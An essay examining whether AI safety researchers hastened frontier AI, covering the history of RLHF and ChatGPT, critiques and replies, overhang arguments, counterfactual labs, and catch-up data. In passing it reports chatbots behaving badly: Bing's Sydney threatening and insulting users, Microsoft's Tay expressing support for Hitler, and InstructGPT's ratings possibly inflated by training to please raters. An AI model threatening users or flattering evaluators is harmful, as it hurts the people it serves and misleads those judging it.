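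Yudkowsky liked the summarisation paper. He has since explained that the researchers realised in advance that the reward model would break down if optimised against too hard, and then measured how much optimisation it could withstand, which he called unprecedented at the time. When a commenter brought this up, Ngo said it moved him slightly from thinking the work had predictably gone wrong towards thinking it had been "a reasonable bet at the time". If Yudkowsky didn't object in 2020, it is hard to blame Christiano for failing to foresee ChatGPT.

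Ryan Lowe led the effort to put the method into OpenAI's products. The result was InstructGPT, which the company announced in January 2022, a year after Christiano left. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's answers, comparing four to nine for each request. Most of the requests came from customers. In the best-known finding, raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time. The extra training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3.

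RLHF made the small model better at doing what people asked, which was most of what the raters were judging. It did not give the model more knowledge than GPT-3, so the raters' preference does not show that RLHF was worth a hundredfold increase in size. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, also objected that the result was probably inflated because OpenAI had trained the model to please the same raters. Ngo conceded that correcting for this could bring the hundredfold figure "a long way down". OpenAI had partly tested for the problem by asking contractors who had produced none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original raters did. But the new contractors were doing the same job under similar instructions, so the test can't show that ordinary users would agree.

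### WebGPT and ChatGPT

John Schulman had been at OpenAI from the beginning and mostly worked on reinforcement learning. He invented PPO, the algorithm InstructGPT used in its final step, and co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with Amodei in 2016. In 2021 he was working on WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 that could search the internet. Ngo, by then a colleague, remembers him presenting it as alignment work, on the grounds that a model that could check facts would be more honest. Several researchers who cared about alignment joined the project. One commenter, who was on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team, says he told everyone involved that this was obviously not a good theory of how to reduce the danger.

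ChatGPT inherited much of WebGPT's code, along with its question-and-answer format and its use of RLHF. OpenAI dropped the web browsing, which was unreliable, so a researcher who was on the team around then described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". Two months after its release, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users, and analysts at UBS could not recall a consumer internet app that had grown faster.

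People from the safety network did much of the work behind ChatGPT, but it is less clear that OpenAI needed their interest in safety to build it. Christiano thinks Schulman, who turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, would have built something equally good without the earlier RLHF research. Habryka answered that Schulman cared about safety himself and would have stayed away from the work if somebody had argued forcefully that RLHF would help commercialise AI. Christiano doubted that, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

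### DeepMind and Anthropic

GPT-1 and GPT-2 attracted little attention at DeepMind. According to Ngo, who worked there from 2018 to 2020, the few people who thought seriously about AGI mostly believed it would need a body, at least a simulated one. A team Legg had founded was building a virtual world called Gaia, where programs were supposed to become intelligent by hunting and eating one another, but Ngo doesn't think anything came of it.

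Irving moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in October 2019 and circulated a memo called "Language Is Enough". Hassabis thought that language was of limited value to a program with no experience of the world. Irving replied that the people who wrote the text had plenty of experience and had put it into words. He knew that OpenAI had models more than ten times larger than GPT-2. He couldn't tell his new colleagues this, but he did tell them to step up their efforts. In 2020 he and Jack Rae started Gopher, DeepMind's first large language model, and he later led Sparrow, a chatbot trained with RLHF. Hassabis had expected Sparrow to fail because the method seemed too easy, but he said afterwards, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot."

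Mallaby writes that Irving's arrival "tipped the balance". Hao gives more weight to GPT-3, whose release in June 2020 convinced DeepMind to put more resources into language. If she is right, DeepMind would have turned to language within about a year anyway. DeepMind was also behind OpenAI, so starting earlier did not immediately advance the most capable models. Its language work mattered more after 2022, when Google drew on it for Gemini, its rival to ChatGPT.

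Anthropic's first paper, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), describes an attempt to train an assistant to be helpful, honest and harmless. Ngo points out that hardly any such assistants existed, so the company was inventing one to have something to align. The researchers said that earlier alignment work had been narrow or speculative because no broadly capable AI was available, and that large language models had removed this obstacle. That is a fair scientific reason for building an assistant, but the one they built was also the forerunner of Claude.

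In 2022 Anthropic applied RLHF to the assistant and reported in a second paper that, in the larger models, the training improved scores on almost all the standard language tests. At that size, at least, a company could make a model obedient without making it less capable. Anthropic later replaced many of the human ratings with ratings from an AI that followed written principles, which made the method cheaper to use on a large scale.

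### Ngo's argument and the replies

Ngo concludes from this history that "alignment research" gradually came to cover nearly anything that made models better. He says the RLHF papers differ very little from the work a far-sighted person who cared only about capability would have done. Amplification, debate and similar ideas were supposed to justify the engineering, but he thinks they essentially never materialized.

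Ngo knows most of the people involved, and he includes himself among those who reasoned badly. But he often relies on memory and on what colleagues told him, and he can be too quick to see bad faith. For instance, some DeepMind researchers defended language models as a safer route to AGI than reinforcement learning. Laboratories then added reinforcement learning to the language models, which Ngo takes as significant evidence that the researchers were insincere. But someone could sincerely believe that a model trained mainly on human writing, with a little reinforcement learning added, is safer than one trained entirely by reinforcement learning.

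Sam Marks, who leads scalable oversight at Anthropic (research on supervising AI whose work people can't easily check), wrote the most substantial reply. He defended starting with RLHF because without that simple baseline, nobody could tell whether debate was working or merely benefiting from the human ratings. He also thought alignment work was bound to help commercially, since many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults, and he wanted Ngo to account properly for the benefits. Marks conceded a lot on the question of timing, accepting many of Ngo's examples of safety research that made AI more valuable and drew in investment. He mainly disputed whether the harm was too great, though he added that companies still compete much more on intelligence than on alignment.

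Irving made a similar admission about his own career when he explained why he had left for the UK government's AI safety institute. He wrote that technical safety work in laboratories "speeds up the overall rate of progress on AI". He had hoped that the benefits would outweigh this, and he still thought the arguments for that view were correct in many cases, but they made him uneasy.

Another reply, from a researcher who had worked on *Safetywashing*, offered measurements. *Safetywashing* compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capabilities. About half the tests correlated strongly with capability, including those for the human preferences that RLHF targets. This supports Ngo's view that safety and capabilities research overlap, but it does not show the direction of causation, because a more capable model may simply do better on a safety test.

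### Would ChatGPT have succeeded without RLHF?

Christiano defends his work on RLHF by arguing that it was not very important to ChatGPT. He wrote in 2023 that the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had only trained the model to imitate good conversations. In his view, people were excited because ChatGPT was easy to access and spoke to them directly, and because few had noticed how good language models had become since GPT-3. He thought people would have noticed soon anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

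Habryka replied that RLHF was approximately the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. This was an overstatement, since ChatGPT used a stronger model, GPT-3.5. He was more convincing on whether others would have done the work anyway. By the end of 2022, he said, no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system except Anthropic, which consisted largely of the same people. DeepMind had one too, but Irving had led it. If the method was obvious, one might expect someone unconnected to this small group to have used it by then.

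Ngo cites the InstructGPT result against Christiano and adds that the GPT-3 in the comparison had already had supervised fine-tuning. This looks like a mistake. The paper used a supervised model as the baseline in one graph, but the GPT-3 that lost to the 1.3-billion-parameter model had not been fine-tuned. The comparison therefore shows that a model trained with both imitation and RLHF beat one trained with neither, which Christiano does not deny. The paper did find that RLHF beat imitation alone when the models were the same size, but by a much smaller margin.

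Both critics also mention Sydney, the chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023. Sydney threatened and insulted users, and it apparently had not been through RLHF. Habryka took this as a sign that imitation alone could not produce a chatbot fit to sell. Another commenter thought Microsoft had just trained it badly, citing the way it repeated itself, which other chatbots without RLHF did not do in the same way. Sydney could also search the web, which gave users another way to provoke it.

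The most plausible reading came from a commenter who suggested that RLHF improves good answers only slightly but does a lot to prevent terrible ones. A company worried about its reputation needs terrible answers to be rare before it can launch. On this reading, OpenAI could have released a chatbot in 2022 without RLHF, but might have had to restrict or withdraw it.

Christiano and Habryka then quantified their disagreement. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, out of a yearly total of $200–500 billion, and credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact. Christiano accepted the $10 billion as an increase of 2–5%. If progress were proportional to investment, a year of that extra investment would bring progress forward by 1–2.5 weeks. Habryka thought this money mattered several times more than average AI investment because more of it went towards AGI.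 He also feared a race between Google and Microsoft.

| Source of the estimate | Cause | How much earlier advanced AI arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano | His own work at OpenAI, 2017–2020 | A few days |
| Christiano | The release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks |
| Habryka | The release of ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks |
| A commenter on Ngo's post | The whole AI safety community | 2–4 years at most |

The estimates for the release of ChatGPT were made in early 2023, before most of the spending that followed it, so they are probably too low. Both men were also estimating the arrival of very advanced AI, whereas Ellen looked at chatbots and guessed that OpenAI's existence had brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. OpenAI's effect on later systems could still be much smaller if other companies could catch up.

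### When early progress slows later progress

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have created an overhang. People would have underestimated AI for longer, and once they saw what it could do, a surge of investment would have made progress more abrupt. He called neglected language models "dry tinder". On this view, early progress uses up the easy improvements and so slows later progress.

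The argument concerns the time between nearly dangerous AI and dangerous AI. Researchers can learn most from nearly dangerous systems, and governments are more likely to act once those systems exist. The following dates are invented.

| | Nearly dangerous AI | Dangerous AI | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early push | 2031 | 2032 | 1 year |
| Early push, chip supply unchanged | 2029 | 2032 | 3 years |
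| Early push, chip supply grows somewhat faster | 2028 | 2030 | 2 years |
| Early push, chip supply grows much faster | 2027 | 2028 | 1 year |

If the supply of chips sets the date dangerous AI arrives, and the early push does not change that date, the argument works because the world gets two extra years with nearly dangerous AI. If investors respond to the push's success by building more chip factories, dangerous AI arrives sooner. With somewhat faster growth, it arrives two years sooner but people get an extra year to study nearly dangerous AI, which may or may not be worth it. With much faster growth, it arrives four years sooner and people get no extra time to study nearly dangerous AI.

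The period since 2022 looks more like the lower half of the table. ChatGPT set off enormous spending, and according to a figure Ngo quotes, AI investment accounted for 39% of American economic growth in the first nine months of 2025. Ngo remembers Altman arguing, in 2022 or 2023, that faster progress in algorithms would relieve an overhang of computing power. He later heard that Altman was planning to raise huge sums for chip factories, which would add to the overhang. One commenter countered that chip makers are already working at capacity, so extra money can't quickly increase production. That would support the overhang argument over a year or two but hardly over ten, since companies can build factories in that time.

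Ngo complains more generally that safety researchers found overhang arguments for speeding up algorithms, investment and public awareness, each time assuming that something else would hold progress back. Once they have sped up all of these, little is left to hold progress back.

Hardware might not be the limit at the end anyway. Christiano (2026) writes in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that once AI can do all AI research, software could improve more within six months than it has in the nearly ten years since the transformer. The nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the company. Ngo thinks that people who expect such a jump can no longer defend the early push as a way to prevent one. A commenter disagreed, arguing that the jump would still be slower if it happened while the world had fewer chips. The commenter's logic is right, but the early push would then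 make the jump somewhat slower while also making it come sooner.

### What others were close to doing

In 2022, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic each had a chatbot working or nearly so, and safety researchers had done much of the work at all three. Removing any one of these teams would have caused little delay, because the other two labs would still have had a chatbot. If all three teams had been missing, researchers outside the network could have replaced them, such as those at Google who had built the chatbot LaMDA without RLHF.

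RLHF for language models is the clearest case of work that nobody else was doing. Christiano's group began when most of the field thought it impractical, and worked on it for nearly five years before it led to a product. But the method cost little to use, and the 2017 paper had already described the main idea for other tasks. Once a company had a model as good as GPT-3.5 and customers complaining that it ignored their requests, its engineers would have started by training the model to imitate good answers and then looked for something better. Without the safety researchers, a polished chatbot would perhaps have come six months to a year later.

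Scaling probably mattered more. Many people could have trained GPT-3, since Google had invented the transformer and had more chips than OpenAI. They lacked a reason to spend so much on one model before it had any obvious use. Amodei had a reason, partly because he wanted a model good enough for safety research, but so did Sutskever and Altman. Without the safety researchers at OpenAI, GPT-3 might plausibly have come about a year later. Without OpenAI as well, the delay would have depended on how long Google and others kept using their chips for smaller projects.

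## Laboratories and discoveries outside the rationalist network

People with no known link to the rationalists made many of the discoveries behind today's AI. Hinton's group in Toronto revived interest in neural networks with AlexNet, and researchers at Google designed the transformer. As with simultaneous discoveries in science, these cases suggest that frontier AI would have arrived without the rationalists.

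How much each case proves depends on whether the network was really absent, whether anyone involved was trying to build general intelligence, and whether the work started independently of DeepMind and OpenAI. For example, the work of a team that only wanted better voice search can be evidence that the methods would have existed without the network, but not that anyone would have invested billions in AGI.

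| Case | Was the network absent? | Was general intelligence the aim? | Before DeepMind and OpenAI, or in response? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain, 2011 | Yes, as far as anyone knows | A distant hope, alongside better products | After DeepMind started, but not in response |
| AlexNet, 2012 | Yes | No | After DeepMind started, but not in response |
| Facebook's AI laboratory, 2013 | Yes | In the long run, for some researchers | Partly in response, since Facebook also tried to buy DeepMind |
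| Transformer, 2017 | Yes | No, the first use was translation | After both, though mostly independent |
| Baidu's scaling study, 2017 | Nearly, but Amodei had worked there | No | After both, though mostly independent |
| Google's chatbots, from about 2018 | Yes, within the team | Partly | Separate at first, less so after GPT-3 |
| DeepSeek, 2023 | Yes, but it used the network's methods | Yes | In response |

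None of these cases passes all three tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, was the only one that plainly set out to build AGI, but it also owed the most to OpenAI. Lenat's team had pursued general intelligence much earlier with Cyc, but they wrote out facts by hand instead of training neural networks. Schmidhuber had the ambition and the technique, and Google later used a type of network he co-invented, but he never had anything like OpenAI's money.

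### Deep learning before 2014

Hinton had worked on neural networks since his student days in the 1960s, and for most of that time computer scientists regarded them as a failed idea. The Canadian government supported his work for much of that period. He told Lewis-Kraus (2016), in *The Great A.I. Awakening*, that his side lacked computing power and data, and kept insisting that "if I had a really big one, it would work". AlexNet proved him right in 2012, and its success did not depend on people who expected a Singularity.

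Google Brain began just as independently. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor who was consulting for Google, had started a small neural-network project there and named it after Marvin Minsky. In early 2011 he ran into Jeff Dean in an office kitchen and described the project, and Dean began spending a fifth of his working hours on it. As a student in 1990, Dean had tried training neural networks on 32 processors. He told Patel, in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, that he had naively expected this to be enough, but that the networks needed about a million times more computing power.

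The Google team spread a single network over 2,000 computers and showed it ten million still images from YouTube. Nobody had labelled the cats in the images, but one of the network's artificial neurons came to respond to them. The network was probably 50 times larger than any earlier one, and in a test with 20,000 image categories it improved on the best previous result by 60%. Dean concluded that Google should keep scaling up, so some people at Google believed in scaling about three years before OpenAI existed.

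They also thought, loosely, about general intelligence. In his staff profile, *Jeffrey Dean*, Dean describes the team as "focused on making progress towards intelligent machines". Noam Shazeer, who joined it in 2012, recalls a friend at graduate school whose New Year's resolution for 2000 was to live to the year 3000 by inventing AI, which Shazeer thought was a good idea. The resolution would have fit on the Extropians' mailing list, though Shazeer doesn't mention any such movement. He first went to Google hoping to earn enough to do AI research on his own.

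Both men were looking back after AGI had become fashionable. In its first year or two, Google Brain had fewer than ten people. Their speech recogniser was the biggest improvement in the field in twenty years, which gave Google a good commercial reason to continue whether or not the work led to AGI.

Other companies had similar reasons. Lewis-Kraus describes Google, Facebook, Apple, Amazon, Microsoft and Baidu competing for researchers from about 2012, sometimes offering starting salaries of over a million dollars. Facebook opened its laboratory in December 2013 under Yann LeCun, who had done postdoctoral research with Hinton, and Zuckerberg himself phoned promising graduate students. Facebook was also interested in buying DeepMind at the time, so it isn't a perfect example of a company outside the rationalist network. But LeCun had worked on neural networks since the 1980s and dismisses warnings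 about extinction, and AlexNet alone was reason enough to hire him.

It is very hard to imagine deep learning failing to take off after all this. It is easier to imagine the companies using it only for speech, photographs and advertising for many years, because none of them had yet put a large share of its computers into one model without a product in mind.

### From translation to the transformer

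Google was using language models long before people called them a route to AGI. In about 2001, Shazeer wrote a spelling corrector based on a language model. In 2007, Dean helped the translation team use a model that counted how often every five-word sequence occurred in two trillion words of text. He cut the time to translate a sentence from twelve hours to about a tenth of a second. Shazeer never thought counting word sequences would produce intelligence.

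Shazeer felt differently when he saw neural networks predict text. The problem was simple to state, the web supplied almost unlimited examples, and he thought a program that solved it well enough could do practically anything. This is very close to the reasoning behind GPT, and Shazeer has no known tie to the network. However, he gave this account in 2025, after the idea was known to have worked.

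In 2016 Google switched Translate to a neural network after nine months' work, and its quality rose overnight by about as much as it had in the previous ten years. More than 500 million people used the service every month, so Google had a commercial motive to build a better network. Google introduced the transformer in 2017. Earlier networks processed a sentence one word at a time, while a transformer processes all the words at once, which suits chips that do many calculations in parallel. According to *AI Transformed*, Shazeer developed its "multi-headed" attention, which lets the network track several kinds of relation between words at the same time.

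Patel asked Dean and Shazeer whether ideas like the transformer are inevitable. Shazeer said it had felt "in the air", but that "you need some group to go do it". One forerunner he named, the neural Turing machine, came from DeepMind in 2014. The transformer's inventors would hardly have missed it, because researchers in Montreal published an attention method for translation that same year. Without DeepMind, the transformer would probably still have appeared within a year of its actual date.

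### Baidu's scaling study

Ng left Google and in 2014 became chief scientist of Baidu, China's dominant search company. MIT Technology Review described a crowd of admirers around him at a start-up conference, where he had come to talk about his plans for deep learning. Three years later, after Ng had left Baidu too, its researchers published the most thorough study of scaling to that date. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of data for translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. The experiments used about 50 years of computing time on graphics chips. In all four areas, the error followed the same kind of curve:

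> Error = constant × (amount of data)^−b

For models that predict words, b was 0.0656, so doubling the training text reduced the error by only 4.4%, and halving the error would have taken nearly 39,000 times as much text. For speech recognition, b was 0.299, so about ten times as much data would have halved the error.

Baidu's researchers recommended scaling as a less risky way to improve products than waiting for a new design, and suggested that companies could use the curves to estimate the computing power needed for a given accuracy. OpenAI later planned GPT-3 in much the same way. But a company choosing products from these numbers would sensibly have invested in speech. Paying for 39,000 times as much text made sense only to someone who thought an excellent word predictor would be worth almost any price. Baidu had the evidence by 2017 and did not build anything like GPT-3 before OpenAI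 did, which suggests that the discovery was easier to replace than the decision to act on it.

The network had some presence at Baidu through Amodei, who worked at the company's Californian laboratory in 2014 and 2015 and helped develop Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. Hestness and colleagues used this system and its 11,940 hours of recorded speech, and credited "Amodei et al." with an earlier curve of the same kind. The Deep Speech 2 paper lists its dozens of contributors alphabetically, so the citation does not show that Amodei led the project.

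Ng had already scaled up networks at Google before he began hiring for Baidu, so Amodei may have learned more about scaling at Baidu than he taught. In that case, a laboratory outside the rationalist network helped shape the views of OpenAI's leading advocate of scaling. Hestness and colleagues also cite a 2001 study of a billion words of text whose results seem to follow a similar curve. The rationalists could not have influenced that study.

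### Google's unreleased chatbots

Google came much closer than Baidu to building a chatbot like ChatGPT first. *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* (Fox Business, 2023), a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, traces the effort to around 2018. Daniel De Freitas, a YouTube engineer who had dreamed since childhood of computers that could hold a conversation, began building a chatbot called Meena as a side project. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong et al., 2020) described Meena in January 2020. By then it had 2.6 billion parameters, more than GPT-2, and had learned from 40 billion words of social media conversations.

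The team asked judges whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation, then averaged the two percentages. They included specificity to catch evasive programs. A dummy program that answered every question with "I don't know" and everything else with "ok" made sense 70% of the time but was never specific, so it scored 35%. Meena scored 79%, at least 23 points more than the other chatbots, and people scored 86%.

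Some months before GPT-3 came out, Adiwardana and colleagues at Google published a case for scaling up chatbots. They explicitly asked whether making a model bigger would be enough to produce good conversation. The score of their chatbot, Meena, rose steadily as the model got better at predicting the next token, and they thought better prediction might bring it up to the human level. They also wrote that free conversation was probably a requirement for "true artificial intelligence", which suggests that they had more than a product in mind.

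Facebook's laboratory presented a rival chatbot three months later. In *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot* (2020), it complained that Google had not released Meena or the exact wording of the question put to judges. It added that the Google employees who chatted with Meena knew which program they were talking to, since some of them wrote "Hi Meena!" The 79% may therefore be too high. Facebook was measuring itself against Google rather than OpenAI, so at least two large companies outside the network would have competed over chatbots anyway.

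Meena's team wanted to release the chatbot, at least in a limited form. Google's leaders refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. In Big Technology's *Why Google Never Shipped Its ChatGPT Predecessor*, Meena's first product manager, Gaurav Nemade, blames worries about public relations and the memory of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released in 2016 and withdrew after users got it to express support for Hitler. Google also had a search-advertising business to protect, which brought in most of its parent company's revenue of nearly $283 billion in 2022.

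Shazeer joined the project, and the team renamed the chatbot LaMDA and gave it more data and computing power. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played recordings of LaMDA answering questions as Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. According to Blake Lemoine, an engineer whom Google later dismissed, the company considered releasing a version in May 2022 but decided against it when his claim that LaMDA was sentient caused internal controversy.

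Google might have kept the chatbot to itself for years, but De Freitas and Shazeer, who built it, left in late 2021 and founded Character. In 2022, the company's software let the public talk to imitations of Socrates and other figures. Even without OpenAI, then, people from Google might have released a large language model to the public at about the same time as ChatGPT. It would probably have had a smaller effect, because Character offered role-play, and Microsoft seems unlikely to have rebuilt its search engine in response. The success of OpenAI's GPT-3 may also have encouraged the two founders to leave and their investors to back them.

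The Singularity movement had also reached Google. Page hired Kurzweil, who built several chatbots there, including Danielle, which was based on a novel he was writing. The idea of superhuman machines was therefore known at Google, although there is no sign that Meena grew out of Kurzweil's chatbots.

### Contamination after 2014

The longer DeepMind and OpenAI existed, the harder it became to find a laboratory they had not influenced, so later laboratories are poor evidence of how AI would have developed without the rationalist network. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Google Brain had an AGI laboratory as its sister company. In 2018 Google researchers made the smaller version of their language model BERT the same size as OpenAI's GPT-1 so that they could compare the two. Google merged Google Brain and DeepMind in 2023, so Google Brain is no longer available as a separate comparison.

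DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has no known link to the rationalists, but the company built on OpenAI's work. Liang, who runs a Chinese hedge fund, founded DeepSeek in 2023, after ChatGPT's release, to pursue AGI. In January 2025 its R1 model came close to matching o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had first shown four months earlier. OpenAI had already shown that this approach worked, which removed much of the financial risk for DeepSeek. DeepSeek also trained R1 with a variant of PPO, the algorithm Schulman invented at OpenAI.

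DeepSeek's early history offers slightly clearer evidence. Before ChatGPT came out, Liang's fund had assembled about 10,000 Nvidia chips, as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3, though of a newer and faster kind. A rich firm outside the network was therefore willing to buy computing power on this scale for AI. But GPT-3 was already famous, so this doesn't show what Liang would have done without OpenAI. Other Chinese companies, such as Alibaba, also made their largest investments in language models after GPT-3. They are good evidence of how quickly a follower can catch up, but not of how soon any of them would have developed such models without GPT-3 to follow.

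Contamination weakens some later evidence more than the rest. The transformer is still strong evidence despite its date, because Google would have wanted better translation whether or not OpenAI existed.

### Hao and Ngo on inevitability

Hao argues in her book that everything OpenAI did was "the opposite of inevitable". By her account, OpenAI kept justifying more powerful models by assuming that AGI was coming regardless and that society should prepare by getting used to them. She thinks the race depended on OpenAI's particular combination of billionaire backers, an unusual ideology, and Altman's drive, contacts and talent for raising money. Her argument also has a political purpose, since she says in an interview with the climate news outlet Drilled that AI's present course is not inevitable, which implies that people can still change it.

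In a footnote to *What just happened?*, Ngo replies by pointing to the falling price of computing and adds that her book often tries to "score points" against the technology industry. He takes her to mean that only OpenAI could have produced large language models, but the passage he quotes is about the models' rapidly rising cost and the race to scale them up. Cheaper computing is a good answer to the claim that only OpenAI could have built them, but a weaker answer to the claim about cost and the race, because a laboratory that waits for prices to fall is unlikely to frighten its rivals into spending billions.

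Google's record supports Hao on timing. In early 2020 Google had the chips, the transformer, a working chatbot, and a published argument for making the chatbot better at prediction, but its leaders still preferred smaller projects. OpenAI's leaders chose larger ones with less money, and their beliefs about AGI are the most obvious explanation.

But Hao's claim that it could only have happened at OpenAI is too strong. Dean and Shazeer believed in scale, and so did Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. He argued in a 2019 essay, "The Bitter Lesson", that methods that exploit more computing power keep beating those built on human insight. Ngo names the essay as one of the two public ones closest to a long document on scaling that Amodei wrote in about 2018 and never released. Sutton worked for DeepMind at the time, but he drew his lesson from decades of research on chess, Go,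 speech and vision. With such people around and prices falling, somebody would have persuaded a rich company to try.

If neither DeepMind nor OpenAI had existed, a model like GPT-3 and the boom that followed ChatGPT would probably each have come one to three years later. The delay would have been closer to one year if Google's chatbot team had kept enlarging its model without GPT-3 to spur it on, and closer to three if Google's leaders had kept refusing. A company that openly bet billions on AGI, rather than on better products, might have taken longer still to appear, as there is no sign of one in the pre-2014 evidence.

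### Which laboratory would have led

Without the rationalist network, the most likely leader in AI would have been Google, with Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu behind it. Some rationalists think the network did good because, in their view, AGI would otherwise have come out of Google, Facebook or the finance industry, where people cared much less about its dangers. Finance is a plausible source, since DeepSeek came out of a hedge fund.

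This argument is about who leads AI development, so it doesn't answer the charge that the network made AI come sooner. Suppose a safety-minded laboratory builds AGI in 2030, and Google would have built it in 2033 without the network. The network would have given the world a more careful developer but three fewer years to prepare. A person could reasonably welcome or regret that exchange.

It is also doubtful that Google would have been less careful. It held its chatbot back for more than two years, while OpenAI, which the network had helped to create, released one. Google's leaders were worried about offensive answers and bad publicity rather than extinction, so their caution might not have led to much research on alignment, but it did slow the technology's release. Without OpenAI, Google would have had less reason to hurry, since much of its caution disappeared once it had a serious competitor.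 In February 2023 it announced its chatbot Bard on the eve of a Microsoft event, and said it wanted testers to have it even if it wasn't perfect.

Facebook is a better example of what the rationalists feared, because the head of its laboratory dismissed the danger altogether. If Facebook had led the field, the people building the most capable models would probably have done very little work on keeping them under control.

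Some rationalists also apply the overhang argument here. They expect that late starters would have advanced faster, and with fewer people watching for danger. If late starters caught up quickly, a three-year delay to GPT-3 might have shrunk to one year by the time of much more powerful models.

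## What trend and replication data say about inevitability

Researchers have measured how long other developers take to match a leading AI model, and have tried to separate the effects of better chips and better methods. If rivals always caught up within months, or if progress simply followed the price of computing, the rationalists could not have changed the timing much. But all of these measurements come from a world in which DeepMind and OpenAI existed, so they can't directly show how fast AI would have progressed without them.

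### Matching GPT-3

GPT-3 is the best-studied case. *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a 2022 Rethink Priorities report by Ben Cottier, compares it with eight other large language models. DeepMind finished a better model, Gopher, seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020. Meta took 23 months to produce OPT-175B, the first successful deliberate copy.

The rationalist network had helped fund DeepMind, and Irving, who helped start Gopher, had come from OpenAI. Gopher is therefore weaker evidence that GPT-3 was coming anyway than the seven-month gap between them suggests. Apart from Gopher, the earliest similar model Cottier found dates from May 2021, a year after GPT-3. He also estimates that OpenAI held its paper back for about four months, which would make its lead longer than the publication dates suggest.

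All these developers had seen GPT-3 work before they finished their own models. Cottier concludes that Google and DeepMind already had the engineers, data and computing power, but had not realised how useful such a model would be or how predictably it would improve with size. OpenAI demonstrated both at its own expense. A lag after publication therefore measures how long it takes to copy a success, and leaves out the time rivals would have needed to decide on the project themselves. That time could have been most of the delay for a model that cost tens of millions of dollars and had no obvious use.

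Cottier estimates that if OpenAI had not published its papers, another developer would have discovered either the scaling laws or a model as capable as GPT-3 in about six months, with a 90% chance that it would have taken between one and 18 months. Six months seems short for the model, because DeepMind needed seven even with the paper. It is more plausible for the scaling laws, since Baidu already had similar curves. Cottier acknowledges that such figures are weak, and says that many of his main conclusions come from argument and intuition rather than hard evidence.

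The lag can also overstate how long other companies would have taken without GPT-3. Once OpenAI sold access to it, they had less reason to train their own models. Some of Meta's 23 months may reflect a lack of urgency, and without GPT-3 somebody might have hurried to be first.

### Open and Chinese models in 2026

Since then, followers have caught up faster. According to the research group Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Most of the leading open models are Chinese. One of them, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, scored 151.6 on Epoch's capability index in April 2026, slightly more than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 had scored five months earlier.

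Other comparisons give longer lags. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure is probably more accurate, since developers can train towards public tests, deliberately or not. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the gap at six to seven months in cyber skills such as hacking. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on only 12 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published.

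Even a ten-month lag suggests that the frontier would not fall back far if one leading company closed tomorrow. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of losing a leading company in 2015 or 2020, when there were few leaders to copy.

### Chips or methods

Ngo's point about falling hardware prices is a good reason to think founders hardly mattered. Cottier estimates that GPT-3 cost OpenAI $49 million in computing, including experiments and failed attempts, and that OPT-175B cost Meta $6 million two years later. The cost of the final training run alone fell from $12 million to $1.7 million. Meta's chips were up to six times as efficient, which could account for most of that sevenfold drop. So a company willing to spend an eighth of what OpenAI spent could have built its own GPT-3 by 2022 without any special belief in AGI.

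That is still a two-year delay. Some of Meta's saving came from methods and software that other developers had published in the meantime, and the delay might have been longer without them.

Since then, computing power may have mattered less than methods. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in what models can do. Kaplan, who co-wrote the scaling laws paper, still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. But Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and he says outsiders' guesses have usually been too high.

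Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure the two contributions separately. They combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score and assumed that, for a given training method:

> Capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra computing power and b is the quality of the method. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each family differ in size but share a method. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computing power needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six, each year. The leading models' scores rose by 0.55 a year overall, so better methods accounted for a little over half of the improvement.

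The yearly saving in computing power is very uncertain, ranging from none to fiftyfold depending on the Llama family. Kaplan's remark that outsiders' guesses were high suggests that the true figure may be more than sixfold, because if a model used less computing power than outsiders believed, more of its score must come from its methods.

Particular teams matter more if progress comes from methods rather than chips, because a laboratory can keep a method to itself, while chip makers sell to everyone. For example, DeepMind's Chinchilla research revised OpenAI's scaling laws and, by Cottier's estimate, cut the computing needed for a given performance by about two thirds. In the formula, a threefold reduction adds 0.168 × ln 3, or 0.18 points, which is four months of progress at the frontier. Without DeepMind, the field would have been four months behind if nobody else had found the same result.

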